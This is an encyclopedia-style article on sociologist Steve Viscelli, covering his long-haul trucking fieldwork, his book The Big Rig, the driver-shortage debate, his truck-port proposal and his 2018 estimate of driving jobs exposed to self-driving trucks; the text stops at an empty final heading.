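# Steve Viscelli, sociologist of trucking labor and automation

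## Graduate training, six months as a truck driver, and The Big Rig

Steve Viscelli is an American economic sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how companies recruit and pay truck drivers and how self-driving trucks might affect their jobs. As a graduate student, he trained and worked for about six months as a long-haul truck driver, sleeping in the truck. His first book, *The Big Rig: Trucking and the Decline of the American Dream* (2016), is based on that work and more than 130 interviews.

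Viscelli's fieldwork bears on the automation debate because forecasts of lost jobs tend to start from the total number of drivers. About 3 million Americans drive trucks, according to a government figure cited in *The Big Rig and the Sociology of Work* (King, 2018). But they do quite different kinds of work on quite different terms, and a machine that can drive on an interstate would replace only some of that work. Predicting which jobs would go, and judging how good those jobs are now, requires knowing how the industry divides up its labor, which Viscelli studied for a decade before he wrote about automation.

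Viscelli holds a bachelor's degree in philosophy from Colgate University, a master's in anthropology from Syracuse University and a doctorate in sociology from Indiana University, according to *Steve Viscelli*, his profile at Penn's Kleinman Center for Energy Policy. One page of the University of Pennsylvania sociology department lists a sociology degree from New York University instead of the Colgate degree, but Equitable Growth's *Steve Viscelli* matches the Kleinman profile. At Syracuse he learned ethnography, in which researchers live or work among the people they study. His Indiana dissertation, finished in 2010 after five years of research and writing, was about work and employment relations in long-haul trucking, according to his *Expert Report on the Similarities of Lease-Operators of Celadon* (2024). He wrote that report around the start of 2017 for drivers suing Celadon, a large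 carrier, and the federal truck-safety agency posted it in 2024.

### How the industry works

Trucking companies that carry other firms' goods come in two main kinds. A truckload carrier fills a trailer with one customer's freight and takes it straight to its destination, for instance paper towels from the factory to a retailer's distribution center. A less-than-truckload carrier picks up a few pallets from each of several customers, combines them at a terminal, runs full trailers between terminals, and breaks the loads down again for local delivery. Truckload drivers mostly work alone, while less-than-truckload terminals put a company's workers together on one dock, which made organizing easier, as Ryan Haney, a truck driver and union member, points out in his Labor Notes review of *The Big Rig*.

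From 1935 the federal government limited price competition and the entry of new firms in trucking. Viscelli (2018) explains the economic reason in *Expert Report on the Similarities of KLLM Transport Services Lease-operators*. Trucks are interchangeable and easy to buy, so new firms enter whenever hauling is profitable. Firms can't store trucking services for later sale, so when demand drops, they will haul at a loss to cover their fixed costs. Regulation limited this competition, and under its protection the International Brotherhood of Teamsters, the drivers' union, built enormous power. By the mid-1960s its National Master Freight Agreement, a single contract, covered most of the country's unionized freight drivers, and employers outside it paid close attention to its terms. In a 2021 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Steve Viscelli*, he said the typical driver at the end of the 1970s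 earned well over $100,000 in today's dollars and could sleep at home.

Deregulation began in the late 1970s, and Congress wrote it into law in 1980. It removed the federal limits on which companies could carry what freight and where. Most of the leading less-than-truckload firms went out of business over the following decades. Total compensation per mile in long-haul trucking, including benefits, fell by 44 percent between 1977 and 1987, a figure Viscelli takes from the transportation researchers Thomas Corsi and Joseph Stowers.

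Most long-haul drivers are paid by the mile, a form of piecework. Companies adopted it when they had no way to see what drivers were doing, because a driver on hourly pay could stop at a diner and still get paid. Burks, Kildegaard and colleagues (2023) explain in *When Is High Turnover Cheaper?* that the pay is based on a standard number of miles for each trip, not the odometer reading. Drivers therefore earn nothing for a detour or a two-hour wait at a warehouse.

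Under federal hours-of-service rules, as Viscelli described them in 2018, a driver could drive for at most 11 hours between 10-hour breaks, and could not drive once 14 hours had passed since the last break ended. A driver who came on duty at 6 a.m. had to stop driving at 8 p.m., no matter how much of the day they had spent waiting. Drivers were also limited to 60 hours on duty in 7 days, or 70 in 8, and a 34-hour rest reset that count to zero.

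Drivers are paid only for miles, and every logged hour of waiting counts against their weekly limit, so they under-report their work. Viscelli said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a driver who logs 45 or 50 hours may really work 80 to 90, and that companies use the logged hours to check whether they comply with the minimum wage.

### The fieldwork as a research design

Viscelli told FleetOwner in *The Real Deal* (2018) that he began by asking why truckers worked such incredible hours and whether new computers in the cab would reduce their sense of autonomy. He took the driving job before doing any interviews, partly so that he wouldn't face veteran drivers as a complete novice. He went in without knowing what the training would involve, so that he would experience the job in the same order as any recruit.

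In 2005 a large truckload carrier sent Viscelli a bus ticket to a driving school three states from home. For two weeks the recruits spent about half of each day in a classroom, learning about log books and the theory of shifting, and the other half in a parking lot with an old truck. They had to learn to double-clutch, which means pressing the clutch twice for each gear change and letting the engine speed fall by exactly the right amount in between. If a driver gets this wrong at an intersection, the truck grinds to a halt. Many of the recruits had lost manufacturing jobs or grown too old for construction, and Viscelli saw men cry at the thought of going home to say they had failed. One of his trainers later told him that the school was basically a two-week job interview. Viscelli told FleetOwner that many companies hire fewer than half of the people they bus in.

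He passed, and started at 25 cents a mile, later 26. The company guaranteed $500 a week, which at the starting rate equals 2,000 miles; in his better weeks he made $1,200 or $1,300. He stayed out for 12 to 19 days at a stretch. Counting only his time on duty, he earned about $9.42 an hour, according to Popp, in *Eighteen Wheel Blues*, an interview for Penn's alumni magazine that also prints an extract from the book. (Popp gives four months of driving where other accounts say six. Viscelli's own six months include applying and training, which probably explains the difference.)

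The extract shows what this method can pick up. On Monday, July 4, the company told him to take a trailer of automotive glass 210 miles to a factory near Columbus, Ohio. He would be thirty miles from the city by 6 p.m. that day, but the factory didn't want the glass until 12:30 p.m. on Wednesday. He asked for an earlier slot and got one two hours earlier, so he spent all of Tuesday at a truck stop, 700 miles from home, earning nothing. He couldn't find anyone to blame, because his manager hadn't planned the load, the planners had only the loads that the sales staff sent them, and the sales staff could sell only what customers wanted moved. A pay record for that week would show a low total, but not the reason for it or the fact that the driver had no one to complain to.

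Viscelli then began interviewing drivers at a truck stop where major interstates meet. He stood with a clipboard in the lounge that drivers have to walk through and asked everyone who came by whether they were on a break. He recalls asking 103 or 104 people to get his first 100 interviews, most of which lasted an hour or longer. He eventually did more than 130 interviews, 100 with drivers and the rest with owners, managers and other staff at a range of companies. His hypothesis was that drivers who had worked in the industry when the Teamsters were strong would think better of the union than newer drivers did, and the interviews supported it. He had not expected owner-operators from that period, who had never belonged to the union, to approve of it too, but they told him they had made more money when it was in power.

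Viscelli calls these drivers randomly selected. About 96 percent of the drivers asked agreed to take part, so refusals can hardly have skewed the sample. But it included only long-haul drivers who stopped at one place and had time to talk. It missed those who had already quit, in a business where a company may lose most of its drivers within a year.

Viscelli's experience as one recruit at one carrier in one year cannot establish what the typical driver earns or whether other carriers treat people better. He also had a doctorate to go back to, so he never had to decide whether to stay on after the first year. The more contentious half of the book is about drivers who lease their trucks. Viscelli drove as an employee, so his account of them rests on interviews and documents.

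### The argument of The Big Rig

The introduction to the book asks where all these bad jobs came from. Viscelli's answer starts with competition and then follows a driver's career.

After deregulation, truckload carriers competed mainly on cost, and they can ignore the time drivers spend waiting because they don't pay for it. If a carrier tried to charge a big retailer for every hour its trucks sat at the retailer's docks, the retailer could switch to a competitor that would wait for free. No single carrier can fix the problem, so customers keep wasting drivers' time, even though carriers can now use satellite tracking to see exactly how long each truck waits.

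Experienced drivers can move to better jobs at less-than-truckload firms or private fleets, which carry only their owner's goods, so the big truckload carriers depend on beginners. Smaller firms seldom hire anyone with less than a year's experience, because beginners are expensive to insure and slow to become productive, but the largest firms run their own schools. Displaced workers and veterans can often use federal grants or benefits to pay for truck-driving courses.

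Training debt then keeps beginners from leaving. At KLLM, a carrier of refrigerated freight, students had to work for the company for a year or repay $4,000 at 12 percent interest. Viscelli told FleetOwner that such bills run as high as $7,000. Changing employers wouldn't help much, because the other companies that hire beginners offer similar work and pay. The economists Mitchell Hoffman and Stephen Burks found that training contracts significantly reduced quitting, and that hiring inexperienced drivers can be unprofitable without them. A carrier could cite the same result to defend these contracts, since a firm that cannot recover the cost of training may stop training people.

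In 2018, Viscelli calculated what this first year pays. Recruits hear that they can make $55,000, but many end up with $34,000 for 80-hour weeks, which is about $8 an hour over 52 weeks. He added that this was "not even minimum wage", which was true in many states but not under the federal minimum of $7.25. The hourly figure depends heavily on the hours assumed. Official statistics at the time showed heavy-truck drivers making around $20 an hour because, he said, the government divided annual pay by a 40-hour week. A driver who earns $40,000 a year working 70 hours a week makes about $11 an hour.

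When the training contract runs out, the driver has a year of experience and could leave for a better job. In Viscelli's account, the company then suggests that the driver become an independent contractor, whom the law treats as a small business, and sign a lease-purchase agreement for a truck, with the promise of owning it one day. Right after deregulation, carriers had turned to existing owner-operators to escape union wages, but falling rates bankrupted many of them, and the survivors wanted to choose their own loads, which disrupted the carriers' planning. Viscelli argues that from the mid-1990s, carriers set out to create more compliant contractors, using recruiters and the trucking press. In the mid-1970s, only half of owner-operators had leases of 30 days or more with a carrier, and most of those could still haul for others. By 1997, 90 percent worked under a permanent lease to one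 company.

Such a contractor can face $1,500 to $2,000 a week in expenses before earning anything. He has the formal right to refuse loads. Charles Hallmark, a KLLM driver who did not want to go to the East Coast, testified that he turned down two loads to North Carolina, waiting a day after the first and again after the second, and was then offered a third. "I took their potatoes to North Carolina," he said. If the company controls the only work available and the driver is paying for the truck, the right to refuse has little practical value. This is why Viscelli considers most of these drivers workers and not businesses. In legal terms that would make them "misclassified", although in his court reports he disclaims any opinion on the law.

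Viscelli estimated that contractors at truckload firms like Celadon earn 15 to 25 percent less per unit of work than employees of comparable firms. A Celadon manager testified that perhaps 5 to 10 percent of drivers completed a lease-purchase, while Viscelli thought the share who paid off a truck was probably below 1 percent. Viscelli produced his estimates for the plaintiffs' side and says exact ones are difficult without specific data, but even by the manager's estimate, at least 90 percent of drivers did not complete a lease-purchase.

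Viscelli answers the objection that nobody forces drivers to sign by arguing that they cannot fully understand what the arrangement will cost them until they have tried it, and that employers shape their beliefs beforehand. He calls this a "class project" of the employers, which persuaded many drivers that they were small business owners. It also divides the workforce. Many of the drivers he interviewed thought truckers should strike, but according to King's account of the book, high turnover and contracting leave few people in a position to organize a strike.

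### Reception

Three sections of the American Sociological Association, those on organizations and work, inequality, and labor, gave the book their 2017 book awards (University of Pennsylvania, *Steve Viscelli awarded three ASA Section Outstanding Book Awards 2017*, 2017). In *The Big Rig*, a review for *Contemporary Sociology*, Upton (2017) credited Viscelli with explaining how deregulation and collective action by employers had degraded the work. The publisher's page, University of California Press' *The Big Rig*, selects favorable comments. It includes praise from the *American Journal of Sociology* for the book as a strong contribution to scholarship on work and occupations, and a prediction from *Men & Masculinities* that it would become the "touchstone study" of US trucking. It also includes praise from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, who had been Viscelli's postdoctoral mentor.

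Haney, a working driver who reviewed the book, found some of the sociological jargon hard to get through but thought drivers would immediately recognize themselves in the interviews. He most valued the account of how employers had worked together to push the union out.

### Is there a driver shortage?

The American Trucking Associations, the industry's main trade body, has long said the country is short of drivers, and in 2019 it predicted a shortage of 160,000 by 2028. It points to an aging workforce and the industry's failure to attract many people beyond its traditional pool of white working-class men. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association responds that the only shortage is of pay and decent treatment (Lockridge, 2019, *Labor Department Analysis Questions Driver Shortage*).

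Viscelli is close to the second position. While working on a project about agricultural drivers for the state of California, he learned from state license records that about 435,000 people there held the license for the largest trucks. About 145,000 jobs required it, so there were three license holders per job. Most of them had spent weeks or months, and often their own money, qualifying. He infers that a great many tried the work and decided against it. This is plausible, but the ratio alone doesn't prove it, because some of the 435,000 must have retired, fallen ill, or found something they liked better for reasons unrelated to trucking. He was less dismissive in 2018, when he told FleetOwner that the industry was failing to attract and keep younger workers, and called this an obvious problem that had been building for years.

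The economists Burks and Monaco tested the claim of a driver shortage with national data in *Is the U.S. Labor Market for Truck Drivers Broken?* (2018) and published a shorter version in the Labor Department's *Monthly Labor Review* in March 2019. They concluded that the market for drivers was often tight but worked about as well as any other blue-collar labor market, according to the extracts in Overdrive's *Federal report casts serious doubt on ‘driver shortage’*. People enter the occupation when pay rises and leave when it falls, so there is no reason to expect a lasting shortage. The trade body's chief economist, Bob Costello, objected that the shortage had always been mainly in long-haul truckload and would not show up in figures for all truck drivers.

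Burks and colleagues took up that objection in 2023. A driver shortage should have raised truckload wages relative to those in similar jobs, but hourly earnings in home building have stayed above those in long-haul trucking almost continuously since about 2000. An industry-sponsored forecast from 2005 projected a shortfall of 111,000 drivers by 2014 "in the absence of substantial market adjustments", and the market did adjust as truckload pay rose and new groups of people took up driving. No public data series isolates long-haul truckload drivers, so the earnings comparison relies on broader groups that include office staff. The case against a shortage is therefore weaker for this segment than for the occupation as a whole.

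The segment stands out for its turnover, which averaged 92.7 percent a year at large truckload carriers from 1996 to early 2023, compared with 11.8 percent for long-distance drivers at less-than-truckload firms over a slightly shorter period. Even at the bottom of the Great Recession, when blue-collar jobs were scarce everywhere, the rate at large truckload carriers was 39 percent. Burks and colleagues explain this with a model of a carrier's costs. The carrier can pay more to make up for bad conditions, send trucks out of their way to get drivers home regularly, or accept that drivers will quit and keep replacing them. The cheapest mix includes a lot of quitting, so managers always have seats to fill and perceive a shortage.

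This agrees with most of what Viscelli found while driving, although he and the economists describe it differently. When asked on the Lex Fridman Podcast what was broken in the economics of trucking, he said that nothing was and that an economist would see a perfect market. His complaint is about who bears the costs, since drivers work unpaid hours and taxpayers help pay to train the next group of recruits. He thought there would be no shortage if drivers earned at least $60,000 a year, which he believes federal rules on time away from home already imply.

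## From Wisconsin to Penn: academic posts, energy policy and the route to self-driving trucks

### Academic posts

In 2010, after his doctorate, Viscelli began a postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Wisconsin funded by the National Science Foundation. He worked with the Center on Wisconsin Strategy (COWS), a policy research center, on ways to move freight with less fuel and better conditions for drivers. In 2013 he became a visiting assistant professor at Swarthmore College, near Philadelphia. Both dates come from a biography in *Regional food freight* by Miller, Holloway and colleagues (2016), a report on a Wisconsin project he advised. He continued the Wisconsin work after the move. The slides for an October 2014 talk, Viscelli and Holloway's *Urban Truck Ports* (2014), give his Swarthmore title next to a COWS email address.

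Viscelli was still at Swarthmore in January 2016, when the Wisconsin project listed him as affiliated with the college at a workshop in Chicago. The University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center for Energy Policy published his short policy paper *Stalled* on February 17, 2017. He probably moved to Penn between those dates, but his biographies give no start date.

Viscelli's biographies give different titles for him at Penn because they date from different years. In 2018 *Science fiction or the future of trucking?*, an article on the university's news site, Penn Today, described him as a lecturer in sociology, a senior fellow at the Kleinman Center and a resident senior fellow with the Robert A. Fox Leadership Program. His later biographies omit the Fox title. His biography at the Upjohn Institute, an employment research organization, has a photo filed in December 2020 and lists him as a lecturer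 and a "faculty fellow" of the Kleinman Center, so his Kleinman title probably changed between 2018 and 2020. His current Kleinman Center profile, which mentions a federal appointment in 2023, lists him as a professor of practice, a title that universities usually give to faculty with experience outside academia. It is unclear when he received that title. His Equitable Growth biography has "Professor of Practice" in the heading and "Lecturer" in the text, which suggests that someone updated only the heading.

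### Why an energy center would host a labor sociologist

In *Stalled*, Viscelli estimated that a typical long-haul truck uses more than 16,000 gallons of diesel a year, while the average car uses about 620 gallons of gasoline. Truck makers have known for decades how to make trucks much more fuel-efficient. The average tractor-trailer got 5.8 miles per gallon, but a demonstration truck built under a federal program got 12.2.

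Labor is a large part of his explanation for why carriers don't buy such trucks. Fuel-saving equipment pays for itself only while the truck is moving, and the average truck sits still for two-thirds of the day, according to *Urban Truck Ports*, a Kleinman Center for Energy Policy web page about his proposal. Unpaid waiting adds to that idle time. High turnover also wastes fuel, because beginners drive less efficiently. An unsigned 2015 white paper, also titled *Urban Truck Ports* and linked from Viscelli's biography by the Wisconsin project, cites studies and industry reports in which skilled drivers operate a truck up to 30 percent more efficiently than new drivers. On this view, an energy policy for trucking has to address how companies use and pay their drivers.

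### The truck port proposal

Viscelli dates his main idea for doing this to about 2010. Long-haul trucks drive both on interstates and in cities, and equipment that saves fuel in one setting often saves little in the other. According to the white paper, air drag and the rolling resistance of the tires cause 28 to 38 percent of a truck's energy losses on interstates but only 12 to 22 percent in cities. Braking causes 15 to 20 percent of the losses in cities and almost none on interstates. A hybrid engine recovers energy from braking, so it could save an estimated 41 percent of fuel in city driving with many stops, but only 5.6 percent over a long-haul truck's usual mix of roads.

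Some features that help a truck on the highway cause problems in the city. Panels that close the gap between tractor and trailer reduce drag, but tight city turns can break them. A highway tractor also needs a bed for the driver, which makes it longer and heavier than a city truck has to be, and the extra weight damages streets. Long-haul carriers keep their trucks for only three to five years, so an expensive improvement that helps on half the trip often won't pay for itself in time.

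Viscelli proposed splitting the trip at truck ports, large lots that government would help build near highway exits outside the congested area around a city. A highway driver would leave a trailer there, pick up another that a local driver had brought out, and head back. A local driver with a lighter, cleaner truck would take the first trailer into the city, preferably outside rush hour. Highway tractors could also pull two long trailers between ports, a combination that can't make the turns in many cities. The white paper estimates that an aerodynamic tractor with two 48-foot trailers moves about 335 ton-miles of freight on a gallon of diesel, compared with about 130 for an ordinary truck.

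The white paper uses a trip from Nashville to Chicago to show why truckers now drive through rush hour. A driver starts work at 8 a.m., picks up the load and leaves Nashville around noon. After nine hours of driving and an hour of breaks, he reaches the edge of Chicago at 10 p.m. He has then reached his 14-hour limit and must take a ten-hour break. He can start again at 8 a.m., when traffic is worst, and he drives into it because he isn't paid to wait. With a truck port, he could drop the trailer at 10 p.m. and a local driver could deliver it overnight.

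Truck ports would change the long-haul job too. Truckload carriers usually send a driver from each delivery to the nearest available load, which can take him further and further from home. With ports, a driver could shuttle between two cities. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Viscelli gave the example of a driver who hauls two trailers from Chicago to Detroit and two back, and is home every night. The white paper compares this to the terminal system that existed before deregulation. It proposes spending public money on infrastructure that would make a better way of organizing the work profitable, rather than returning to government control of prices and routes, which it says had made trucking inefficient.

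It is still disputed whether regular routes are as cheap as sending drivers wherever the next load is. The white paper cites several studies of freight records from J.B. Hunt, a large carrier, in which regular routes did at least as well on key measures of efficiency and gave drivers more time at home. But in Burks and colleagues' cost model, regular time at home is one of the expenses that carriers avoid by tolerating turnover. Ports might lower that expense by concentrating freight in a few places, but only if many carriers used them.

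### Claimed savings and likely costs

The largest number in the proposal is $32 billion a year, which *Stalled* gives as the fuel saving if trucks' fuel economy doubled. Viscelli got it by multiplying 12.8 billion gallons by the diesel price at the time, $2.50 a gallon. The figure is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast of what truck ports would save, because it assumes every truck in the country gets the new technology and doesn't subtract the cost of the trucks, the ports or the extra local drivers.

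The saving also depends heavily on the price of fuel. The white paper warned of much more expensive oil and cited a federal high-price scenario in which diesel reached $4.82 a gallon in 2015 and $7.43 in 2025. In 2017, Viscelli used a price of $2.50, about half the scenario's figure for 2015.

The white paper's example of congestion is the Dan Ryan Expressway in Chicago, which carries about 1,880 inbound trucks between 8 and 9 a.m. If each truck takes up as much of the road's capacity as seven cars, moving 700 of them to another hour would make room for roughly 5,000 cars. The paper equates this with 1.75 extra lanes, which it estimates would cost close to $2 billion to build. But it also notes that widened urban roads soon fill up again. The space left by trucks would presumably fill up too, so the lasting benefit might be more trips at rush hour and not much less congestion.

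The ports would need a lot of land. The white paper describes a system of 300 or more around the country's 60 or so largest metropolitan freight markets, each of which would handle 1,000 to 4,000 tractor-trailers a day. The largest would cover several hundred acres, and Chicago alone might need seven ports with parking for 20,000 to 30,000 trucks. According to the paper, some sites might cost just a few million dollars, but that figure is for a dirt lot with drainage and restrooms, on cheap land that already has suitable highway exits.

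The extra labor is the harder problem. Each load would need a second driver and a second tractor, and the local driver would expect pay for time in traffic and at the loading dock. A carrier that used a truck port would have to pay for these hours, which it now gets free. The unpaid time that Viscelli objects to in *The Big Rig* is therefore one of the main obstacles to his remedy, and the white paper concedes that local hauling would probably need a subsidy.

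In a one-page summary, *The Urban Truck Port Network* (2014), Viscelli and Bill Holloway, a transportation analyst in Wisconsin, called the slow spread of efficient trucks a market failure that public investment could help correct. In *Stalled*, Viscelli suggested a federal diesel tax, with partial refunds for companies that used the ports. He noted that the trucking industry had itself proposed a tax of 10 cents a gallon to pay for infrastructure. Tractor-trailers burned about 28 billion gallons in 2014, so a tax at that rate would raise around $2.8 billion a year before refunds.

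The Wisconsin project, funded by the US Department of Agriculture, looked at whether truck ports could help farmers get food into Chicago. Miller and colleagues, who credit Viscelli as the "concept originator", had planned to analyze companies' shipping records to see what would happen if ports existed. But staff left the partner companies, fuel prices fell, and the researchers ended up with too little data. They held workshops and interviewed people in the business instead, so the project never measured the savings.

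Trucking companies at the workshops were interested. Schneider, one of the largest carriers, already had two private yards near Chicago and wanted more, but didn't have enough freight there to justify building them. Participants also raised questions the proposal had not settled, such as who would own the trailers, keep them safe and run a shared yard. Carriers with regular contracts could use a shared yard more easily than companies that find each load on the open market.

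The project's best working example was a yard that the carrier C.R. England opened in 2015, 56 miles outside Los Angeles, with room for more than 250 tractors and 350 trailers. Long-haul drivers left trailers there, and local drivers took them into the city in natural gas trucks. This shows that splitting the trip can work for a company with steady contracts and enough freight to fill its own yard. It is weaker evidence that splitting would work at a public port where hundreds of small carriers would have to trust each other with their trailers.

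Viscelli has kept promoting the idea. In *The Infrastructure Bill Could Fix Trucking for the Long Haul*, he asked for federal money for a national network and said the ports would be good places to charge electric trucks.

### How he came to study self-driving trucks

Viscelli described his move into automation on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2021. Around 2011, he said, he was on a panel with Peloton, a company working on "platooning", in which one truck follows another very closely to reduce air drag. Peloton's system automated only the acceleration and braking. Viscelli was there because he was interested in fuel-saving technology. He had been looking at double trailers, but some bridges can't bear the weight, and platooning could bring some of the same gains with separate trucks. The founders asked him what following so closely would be like for drivers. He told them truckers wouldn't like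 it, because keeping your distance is the cardinal rule of the job. He later interviewed a few drivers about platooning, including at least one who had tried it. Some enjoyed being in touch with the other driver, while others found the trucks too close.

The second contact came in 2016 or soon after, when he had just finished *The Big Rig*. Uber had recently bought Otto, a self-driving truck start-up, and someone at Uber who had seen the book invited him to tell its engineers what drivers' lives were like and how the technology might improve them. The press was then predicting that all truckers would lose their jobs. Many of the engineers he met instead imagined that a driver who owned his truck could sleep in the back while it kept earning him money. Viscelli later called this the autopilot scenario.

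Annette Bernhardt, a researcher at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, asked Viscelli about the job-loss forecasts then appearing. The forecasts typically started with a large occupational category, such as the 1.8 million drivers of heavy trucks, and assumed that all the jobs would disappear at a chosen rate from a chosen date. Viscelli hadn't thought much about the question, but he told her it couldn't be that simple. She asked him to study it. He had been ready to move on to another topic, but he agreed, and the work led to his 2018 report.

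The only source for the Peloton and Uber episodes is Viscelli's own recollection years later, and he was unsure of the panel's date. His statement that he was about to leave trucking has some independent support. The speaker biography for a talk at Penn, PRECISE's *Autonomous Trucks and the Future of the American Trucker* (2018), lists his current research as the ride-hailing businesses of Uber and Lyft, even though the talk was about trucks. The biography probably dates from 2016 or 2017, because it calls *The Big Rig* "recently released". The University of Pennsylvania Department of Sociology still has the same text on its website, below a newer biography.

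In *Stalled*, Viscelli planned truck ports around human drivers on both parts of the trip. But developers were finding highways much easier to automate than city streets, and a port would let a driverless truck stay on the highway. He made this connection in his 2018 interview with Penn Today and pointed out a risk for energy use. He estimated that self-driving technology could cut the cost of highway trucking by about a third, or by 40 to 45 percent if trucks also became more efficient. At those prices, a lot of freight would move from trains to trucks, which use at least four times as much energy for the same work. Freight transport as a whole could then burn more fuel, even if truck ports made each truck more efficient.

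## The 2018 report on self-driving trucks and jobs

In *Driverless?*, the study Bernhardt had asked him for, Viscelli (2018) estimated that autonomous trucks could replace as many as 294,000 long-distance drivers in the United States, about 14 percent of the 2.1 million heavy-truck drivers whose jobs others had described as at risk. He was at least as worried about the jobs that would follow. He thought cheaper freight and online shopping might create more local driving jobs than automation destroyed, but that most of them would be worse than the old ones unless governments intervened.

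Bernhardt's center at UC Berkeley commissioned the report together with Working Partnerships USA, a Silicon Valley community organization that campaigns for better jobs. It was part of a larger project on several industries, supported by the Ford Foundation, the W.K. Kellogg Foundation and the Open Society Foundations. Viscelli disclosed in an endnote that he had consulted for Uber's self-driving unit and other developers of autonomous trucks, though none of them funded this research.

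### Starting from the developers' plans

Over about a year, Viscelli talked to engineers, computer scientists, venture capitalists, truck makers, trucking firms, drivers and union officials. He doesn't give the number of interviews, so it is hard to tell how common any particular view was.

Viscelli said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he began with the developers because people build a technology to solve a problem they have in mind, so a study of its effects should start by asking what they are trying to build. He found that for many of the engineers, how a trucking company would use their truck was an afterthought.

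Viscelli took this approach to avoid what he calls the "Jetsons fallacy", an idea he got from the head of public policy at Embark, a self-driving truck start-up. *The Jetsons*, a 1962 cartoon set a century in the future, got many of the gadgets right but gave them to a 1950s family with a housewife who pushed the buttons on the food machine. A forecast makes the same mistake if it replaces drivers with robots but leaves the rest of the freight system unchanged. Walmart, for example, placed its stores within a day's round trip of a distribution center because a human driver has to stop and sleep. If trucks could travel twice as far in a day, Walmart would probably run fewer centers, spaced further apart, and the trips its drivers make now would change.

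### Six scenarios

Viscelli described six ways in which companies might use the technology:

- In a human-human platoon, the kind Peloton was building, the driver of the following truck still steers, so the system saves fuel but no labor.
- In a human-drone platoon, one driver leads one or more trucks with nobody on board. Local drivers bring trailers to an autonomous truck port and collect them at the other end.
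- With remote operation, the truck drives itself on the highway, and someone in a control center steers it through local streets. Dock workers take over tasks such as coupling and inspection.
- In the autopilot scenario, the driver handles loading and local streets, then sleeps in the back while the truck drives itself on the highway.
- In exit-to-exit automation, a driverless truck covers the highway stretch between two truck ports, and human drivers do the local legs.
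- In facility-to-facility automation, the truck drives itself the whole way between warehouses or terminals that lie close to an interstate.

Viscelli considered exit-to-exit automation the most likely scenario. The main developers were aiming for it, and a truck that can drive only on highways could still be very profitable, while a car with the same limit hardly could. Embark was already hauling freight this way, with a safety driver on board, and passing the trailers to human-driven trucks from the leasing company Ryder. Nearly everyone he talked to thought that reliable driving on local streets was decades away. He expected some facility-to-facility service to follow where terminals are right next to an exit.

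The American Trucking Associations preferred autopilot, which Viscelli called highly undesirable in 2018 and reassessed in 2020. He based his objection on a typical load of about 500 miles. The driver spends several hours picking it up, then has to sleep in the moving truck while it drives the 450 highway miles. That takes about nine hours, an hour short of the 10-hour break the law requires. Unloading and picking up the next load take another six to eight hours, and then the truck sets off again. The closest schedule Viscelli had seen was that of drivers who train beginners on the road and often work more than 100 hours a week.

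He thought the human-drone platoon was best for drivers. The lead driver would be responsible for two or more loads, so a mistake would cost more and a skilled driver would be worth more to the company. The driver could also get home more often, as in his original truck port plan. The following truck would need to do less than a fully autonomous one, because a person in front would deal with bad weather, construction and erratic traffic.

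Viscelli added this scenario himself, adapting a military idea for fuel convoys; the other five came from developers. When he suggested it to engineers, they told him that the following truck would have to be able to drive on its own anyway, because it might lose its link to the leader or a car might cut in between. If they are right, the platoon saves much less engineering work than he hoped. The US Department of Transportation later left the scenario out of a workshop on the labor effects of automation because no developer was working on it. Some months after that, a company called Locomation took up a variant in which the second truck also has a driver, who rests while following.

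The prediction of higher pay is also questionable. Viscelli said on the podcast that 30 or 40 years of new technology had deskilled truck driving and pushed wages down, and that anyone who expects the next device to help drivers has to explain how it would. The same standard applies to his own proposal. He compared platoon leaders to the drivers who pull two or three trailers today, but many of those drivers work for unionized companies, so their good pay may come as much from the union as from the extra trailers.

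### How he got to 294,000

To decide which jobs were exposed to automation, Viscelli asked whether a truck could handle the roads involved, whether separating the highway driving from the driver's other tasks would be profitable, and whether the companies had enough capital and expertise. Truckload carriers with ordinary or refrigerated trailers met these criteria best. Less-than-truckload and parcel drivers who haul full trailers between their own company's terminals came next. He left out flatbeds, tankers and other specialized equipment, as well as most private fleets, whose drivers often unload goods and drive in cities.

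No data source counts drivers in these categories, so Viscelli estimated their numbers from revenue. He took the revenue of the largest carriers in each segment from the trade paper *Transport Topics* and divided it by revenue per driver. He calculated revenue per driver from a handful of companies that do only one kind of hauling, using driver counts from *Commercial Carrier Journal*. Five ordinary truckload carriers, for instance, had $1.503 billion in revenue and 8,619 drivers, or about $174,000 per driver.

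| Segment | Calculation | Exposed jobs | Average yearly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truckload, ordinary trailers | $30.5 billion ÷ $174,000 | 175,000 | $46,641 |
| Truckload, refrigerated | $7.6 billion ÷ $209,000 | 36,000 | $53,690 |
| Less-than-truckload, between terminals | $33.7 billion ÷ $266,000, then 40 percent of the result | 51,000 | $69,208 |
| Parcel, between terminals | Tractors at UPS and FedEx not used for less-than-truckload | 32,000 | $59,660 |
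| Total | | 294,000 | |

The two truckload rows make up 211,000 of the total. The pay figures come from a 2014 industry survey, except for parcel, where Viscelli used government data for 2017.

Several of the inputs are shaky. Viscelli excluded one carrier, Heartland Express, because its revenue per driver was unusually low and it reported fewer drivers than trucks, which he took for an error. Including Heartland raises the first row to about 200,000. But three of the five refrigerated carriers he kept also reported fewer drivers than tractors, and excluding them lowers the second row to about 43,000. He described the 40 percent share for less-than-truckload as conservative, although his sources gave figures from 20 to 45 percent. At 25 percent, that row falls to about 32,000. The parcel row counts trucks rather than people, and he conceded that FedEx may use some 9,000 of them for short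 trips to airports. Changing all of these inputs to lower or raise the total gives a range of roughly 265,000 to 330,000, so the estimate is reasonably robust if one accepts his method.

More importantly, the 294,000 figure covers only drivers at big carriers. Viscelli expected many small truckload firms to cut wages or go under once they had to compete with autonomous trucks, but the figure leaves out their drivers. "As many as" is therefore misleading, because more than 294,000 drivers could lose their work.

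### Why 83,000 of the jobs stood out

The 51,000 less-than-truckload drivers and 32,000 parcel drivers had some of the best jobs in the industry. Their pay was higher, and the Teamsters represented workers at UPS and the largest less-than-truckload firms. Few less-than-truckload drivers quit, and they had been with their employer for an average of 7.9 years, compared with 2.8 years for truckload drivers.

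The qualities that make these jobs pleasant also make them easy to automate. The driver goes back and forth between the same two terminals, usually near highways, and does little except drive. Many of these drivers would retire before self-driving trucks arrived, since the median less-than-truckload driver was 49. A younger driver could move to local pickup and delivery for the same kind of company, but would earn about $9,600 less a year.

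### Would the new local jobs be bad ones?

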